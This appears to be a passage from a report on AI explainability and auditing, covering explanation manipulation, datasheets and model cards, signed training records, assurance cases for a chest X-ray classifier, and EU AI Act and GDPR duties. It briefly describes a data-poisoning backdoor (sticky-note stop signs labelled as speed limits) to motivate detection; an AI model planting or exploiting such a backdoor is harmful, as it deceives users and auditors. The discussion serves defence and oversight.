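An independent examiner would have to be able to run the model to check whether the explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank's explanations are useless at that point, because the examiner could test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups.

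A regulator could take this choice away from the bank by fixing the method, the settings and the comparison group in advance. This would stop the bank from picking a convenient explanation after each decision, but the bank would still choose the model. The regulator would also need a reason for preferring one method, and Bordt and colleagues argue that no explanation of a complicated model is uniquely correct.

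Counterfactuals are a better reply, because an examiner can check one with a single run of the model, whatever the provider's motives. A regulator could also require the bank to honour the counterfactual for a fixed period. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a post-hoc explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. That is true of LIME, but a checked counterfactual states correctly what the model does for a given input. Its weakness is that the bank may have chosen it from many other true counterfactuals.

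Explanations can still be useful to an examiner who can run the model, despite the claim that they no longer are. An examiner with limited time has to decide what to test, and a heatmap can help with that, as in the case of the "portable" label. Bordt and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but they object to letting the bank design and run them.

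They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on the question. A bank with a readable model would at least have to disclose the rule it actually used. But it could still choose whichever of many equally accurate rules was easiest to defend.

### Whether people catch more mistakes

Even a correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations for a COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When SHAP was one of the options, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. Krishna and colleagues also cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists understood such tools poorly and could not use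 them effectively to find faults in models.

People don't always make better use of a model they can read. In experiments published by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021, participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but only some participants could see how it calculated them. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. However, people who could see inside the model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

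This result is a serious problem for anyone who expects readability to protect users from errors, because the participants differed only in what they saw of the same model. It fits poorly with the earlier experiment in which highlighted regions helped radiologists find lung lesions, but differences between the tasks could explain this. A trained radiologist can look again at a highlighted region and check the image itself. With a list of weights, an amateur can see how the model priced a flat, but not whether an unusual flat is an exception.

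Checking predictions one at a time is also different from reviewing a model before anyone uses it. Caruana and colleagues found the false benefit of asthma by studying a graph of the whole model, when no patient was waiting for a decision. This single case doesn't show how often reviewers overlook such patterns. To find out, researchers could plant a known error in a model and compare how many reviewers discover it from the model's curves, from SHAP values, or by running the model on their own cases.

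## Documentation, and how it is combined with explanations

A heatmap can show that a pneumonia classifier relies on the word "portable", but not how that word got into the training images or whether anyone has since removed it. The model's weights also don't show which hospitals supplied the images, what the designers intended the model for, or which faults they already knew about, so the developers have to document all of this as they work.

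### Datasheets, model cards and technical files

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions. Its creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data, which uses it suits, and who maintains it. A datasheet for chest X-rays might record that a third of the images came from portable machines, which would alert developers to the label before they trained a model.

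Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a similar document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card covers the model's intended uses, uses to avoid, data and known limitations. It also gives test results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier is right for 95% of 900 light-skinned patients but only 65% of 100 dark-skinned patients. Its overall accuracy is still 92%.

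The technical file required by the EU's AI Act is more detailed. The Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk, and Article 11 obliges providers of high-risk systems to keep such a file. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the system's purpose, general logic and main design choices, with the reasons for them
- datasheets on where the training data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it
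- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the expected accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
- changes over the system's lifetime, and a plan for monitoring it after sale.

The file is meant for authorities and inspection bodies, and the public will usually not see it. In 2026, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form. Inspection bodies must accept this form.

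Voluntary documentation is often incomplete. In 2024, Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. Authors usually filled in the section on training but often left out limitations and test results, which matter most to someone deciding whether to trust the model. Yang, Liang and Zou studied 7,433 dataset cards on the same site. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded.

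These studies measured whether authors had written something, but didn't check whether it was true. It is too early to tell whether technical files will be better, because the duty to write them hasn't started yet.

### Signed records of how a model was made

A developer can write a false document, or quietly change a true one later. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), recommend cryptographic protection for the whole development history. One of their main concerns is attackers who tamper with training data. In their example, an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note and labels them as speed limits of 100. The trained network still reads ordinary signs correctly, so normal tests don't reveal the tampering, but anyone can make it misread a stop sign by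 putting a sticky note on it.

The protection relies on two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file into a short code. Changing a single pixel of an image produces a different code, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A digital signature, made with a secret key, lets anyone check who vouched for the code. Developers can hash and sign the data, every version of the model, the training program, its settings and random seeds, the intermediate results, and their own notes justifying each step.

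An outsider can use these records without understanding a single weight:

1. Hash the installed model and compare the code with the record, to confirm that it is the version that passed the tests.
2. Get some of the original images from the hospitals that supplied them, and check that the copies in the training data have the same codes.
3. Rerun one stage of the training from its recorded starting point, with the recorded data and seed, and compare the result with the recorded one.

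The last check is less exact than the others. Two machines may round numbers differently and so produce slightly different weights, which have completely different hashes. The outsider therefore has to compare the weights themselves and allow for small differences.

According to Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, such checks can prove "with high probability" that nobody poisoned the data, provided that its source is trustworthy. How high the probability is depends on how many images the attacker had to change. If the attacker changed a fraction $f$ of the images and the outsider checks $m$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered image is about

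$$1-(1-f)^m$$

Suppose there are 200,000 training images and the outsider checks 300. If the attacker changed 2,000 images, the outsider has a 95% chance of catching this. If the attack needed only 20, the chance is 3%, and the outsider would need far more of the originals.

A signed label can still be wrong. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel cite research in which up to 30% of the labels in a dataset were wrong, with no attacker involved. A dishonest developer could also train on other data, then invent a consistent history and sign it. Rerunning parts of the training and depositing the hashes with a third party during development both make this harder. More commonly, the records start too late because many developers begin with a network that another company trained.

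Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel illustrate how grouping the heatmaps of all images labelled as speed limits of 100 could expose the sticky-note attack, because the altered stop signs would form a small, separate group. A developer who finds this group can then use records of the training data to trace the images to a supplier and identify every other model trained on them.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

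By this point, an examiner may have a datasheet, some heatmaps, a set of test results and a folder of signed hashes, and has to decide what to conclude from them. Existing software safety standards don't fully fit AI systems, so the examiner can't just work through a checklist. In their 2021 white paper on auditing, Berghoff and colleagues, a larger group that included several technical inspection bodies, suggested that examiners use a method called claims, arguments and evidence.

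A claim is a statement about the system, such as "it finds at least 80% of collapsed lungs". The evidence might be a test in which it found 85%. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the test patients resemble future patients and that none of their images were used in training. Writing out the argument makes it clear that the claim needs both the test result and documentation of where the test images came from.

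Berghoff and colleagues also recommend considering counterclaims. Assessors should repeatedly ask why the system might not be safe, because those who look only for supporting evidence tend to find it.

### An X-ray classifier for a hospital

A hypothetical network looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays so that radiologists can read the most urgent images first. Its developer claims that it finds at least 80% of collapsed lungs. In a test, it found 850 out of 1,000.

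An assessor makes the counterclaim that the network may be recognising chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. According to the datasheet, the training images include patients who were already under treatment. Heatmaps often highlight the drain. The assessor therefore splits the test results:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Number | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
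| With a drain | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 400 | 280 | 70% |

The hospital is worried about the patients without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet. The network misses 30% of them. The datasheet and the heatmaps gave the assessor good reason to suspect a problem, but the assessor needed the test to establish how serious it was.

The developer retrains the network on data from more untreated patients. In a new test, the network finds 372 out of 400 untreated collapsed lungs, or 93%. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true detection rate for these cases is at least 86.9%, with 95% confidence. The earlier evidence came from the previous version, so the developer has to repeat the other tests and sign new records too.

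The assessor can now go through the claims that the hospital would like to rely on:

| Claim | Documentation | Explanations | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training images are unaltered originals from the named hospitals | yes, if signed and checked | no | no |
| The labels are correct | partly, by recording who assigned them | no | partly, if radiologists reread a sample |
| It finds at least 85% of untreated collapsed lungs in similar patients | needed, to show that the test images were new | no | yes, with 95% confidence |
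| It also does so for women over 80 | no | no | no, too few patients |
| It no longer relies on drains | no | partly | partly, by covering the drains |
| It relies on no other shortcut | no | no | no |
| It will work with next year's scanner | no | no | not until the scanner arrives |
| It never misses a large collapsed lung | no | no | no |

The claim about women over 80 fails for lack of data. If the test included 40 of them with untreated collapsed lungs and the network found 37, it found 92.5%, but the margin of error for 40 patients is 19 points, so the true share could be as low as 73%. Model cards that report results for many small groups often have this problem.

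Nothing supports the claim that the network relies on no other shortcut. The assessor thought of drains because doctors know about them, and covering the drains tests only whether the network relies on them. A proof would settle the last claim, but nobody can define a large collapsed lung in pixels, and a proof of pointwise robustness would be of little use to the hospital.

Unlike a proof, this argument depends on judgement to get from evidence to claim, for example the judgement that next year's patients will resemble last year's. Doubts also accumulate. If the hospital's decision rests on five test results that each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all five hold may be only 75%. Claims that rest on datasheets or heatmaps have no numerical confidence level. The argument also covers only the dangers that someone thought to include.

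Still, the hospital is much better off than with the network alone. The assessment exposed a fault that an overall accuracy of 85% had hidden. If the network later misses a patient, the hospital can find out which version read the image, whether the tests covered patients like this one, and who else may be affected. If the developer said that a test was independent and the records show otherwise, the hospital can complain about a specific false statement.

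### What the law requires, and from when

European law gives different groups of people a right to different information about AI systems. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give the organisations that use it instructions that cover its abilities and limits, how to interpret its output and how people should oversee it. Under Article 86, if an organisation bases an important decision about someone on certain types of high-risk system, it must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision when that person asks.

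The Digital Omnibus postponed most of these duties, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

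EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it may have little effect for now, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, and neither does the provider's duty to supply the instructions a bank would need to explain its decision.

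The amended Act exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an undocumented model for years.

The X-ray classifier would normally fall under the 2028 date because it is part of a medical device. The amended Act also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for such products, including the technical file, if the safety laws for those products protect people equally well. The patient may have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only uses listed in Annex III. Emergency triage is on that list, but it is unclear whether sorting X-rays by urgency would count.

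The older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, treats this right as the core of the law on explanations and the AI Act as adding "finishing touches".

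The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or authority, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

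A lender can't satisfy the ruling just by publishing an interpretable model's formula, however faithful, if the applicant couldn't understand it. A lender with an opaque model might satisfy the ruling with counterfactuals. Neither the formula nor the counterfactuals show that the decision was right, but the applicant can use an explanation to spot a wrong entry in their data or to argue that a feature shouldn't count.

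### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

The Act doesn't name any explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to work out which methods best suit its explainability requirements. They took ten methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it leaves out features that matter and whether similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT proposed the first ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

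They also decided which properties each part of the Act requires, giving a mandatory property a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Before scoring the methods, they exclude those of the wrong type. A method that explains only single decisions, for example, can't document a whole model for the technical file. For each remaining method, they average the weighted ratings within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and then average the categories.

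For Article 86, their ratings and formula give these scores for six of the nine methods that remain:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (the smallest sets of features that must be present or absent) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
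| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the instructions (0.84) and the technical file (0.76). Sovrano and colleagues recommend using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence in the file and summarising the results in simple rules or trees. The rankings stayed the same when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2.

The ratings are the weaker part, and the researchers did not vary them. Second to fifth place are practically tied. SHAP's lead depends on its top marks for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues give those marks to exact SHAP values and note that the usual approximations can be less faithful. If an approximate version got two 3s instead of two 5s, its total would drop to 0.67, the same as the counterfactuals' total.

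A method can also score high without answering the question a person is asking. For the invented lender's rejected applicant, SHAP pointed mainly to debt, although paying it off would not have helped. The Austrian ruling suggests that a counterfactual can be enough, and for this applicant it would be more useful. Sovrano and colleagues say their scores are not proof of legal compliance, and they have not yet tested the scores on real systems. The scores are better for ruling out poor candidates, such as LIME, than for choosing among the rest.

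### What supervisors make of explanations

The BSI has become more cautious about explanation methods. In 2020, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel hoped that these methods might one day help people reason about whether an AI system's decisions were correct, at least in some circumstances. They already knew of attacks that alter an input so that the explanation changes completely but the output stays the same. The 2021 white paper credited explanations with exposing faults, but concluded that nobody could fully audit AI systems by formal verification.

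In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (January 2025), the BSI accepts that post-hoc methods help researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but questions whether anyone can use them securely and reliably to assess products or protect consumers. According to *BSI* (2025), a summary by the German technology association Silicon Saxony, two of the reasons are that different methods give conflicting results and that people can manipulate the results.

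A white paper from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, gives a more positive assessment, pointing to considerable progress in explanation methods at a time when companies have to prove that their AI products are safe and conventional software tests may never fully carry over to AI. This conflicts with the BSI's position less than it seems to. In the hospital, the heatmaps were useful because they led the assessor to a test. If the developer had submitted a few heatmaps without drains as proof that the fault was gone, the BSI's objection would have fully applied.

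Financial supervisors face the same problem with banks. In *Managing Explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors worldwide, note that existing rules often require banks to understand and justify their models, which is difficult when the models are opaque. Explanation methods can help, but their results may be inaccurate or unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models if the models perform better and the bank manages the risks properly. Where a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk, or set a floor on the requirement. The floor would apply regardless of what the model computes, like the line of code that could override Kumar's earthquake model.

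Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel thought certification might never offer more than probabilistic guarantees for AI systems. They compared this to a driving test, which doesn't guarantee that someone will always drive safely but does enforce a minimum standard. An AI system could take a similar test before approval, and its users would have to know the remaining risk and the conditions under which the result is valid. They added that, for especially critical uses, authorities could ban systems that can't be shown to keep the risk acceptably low.
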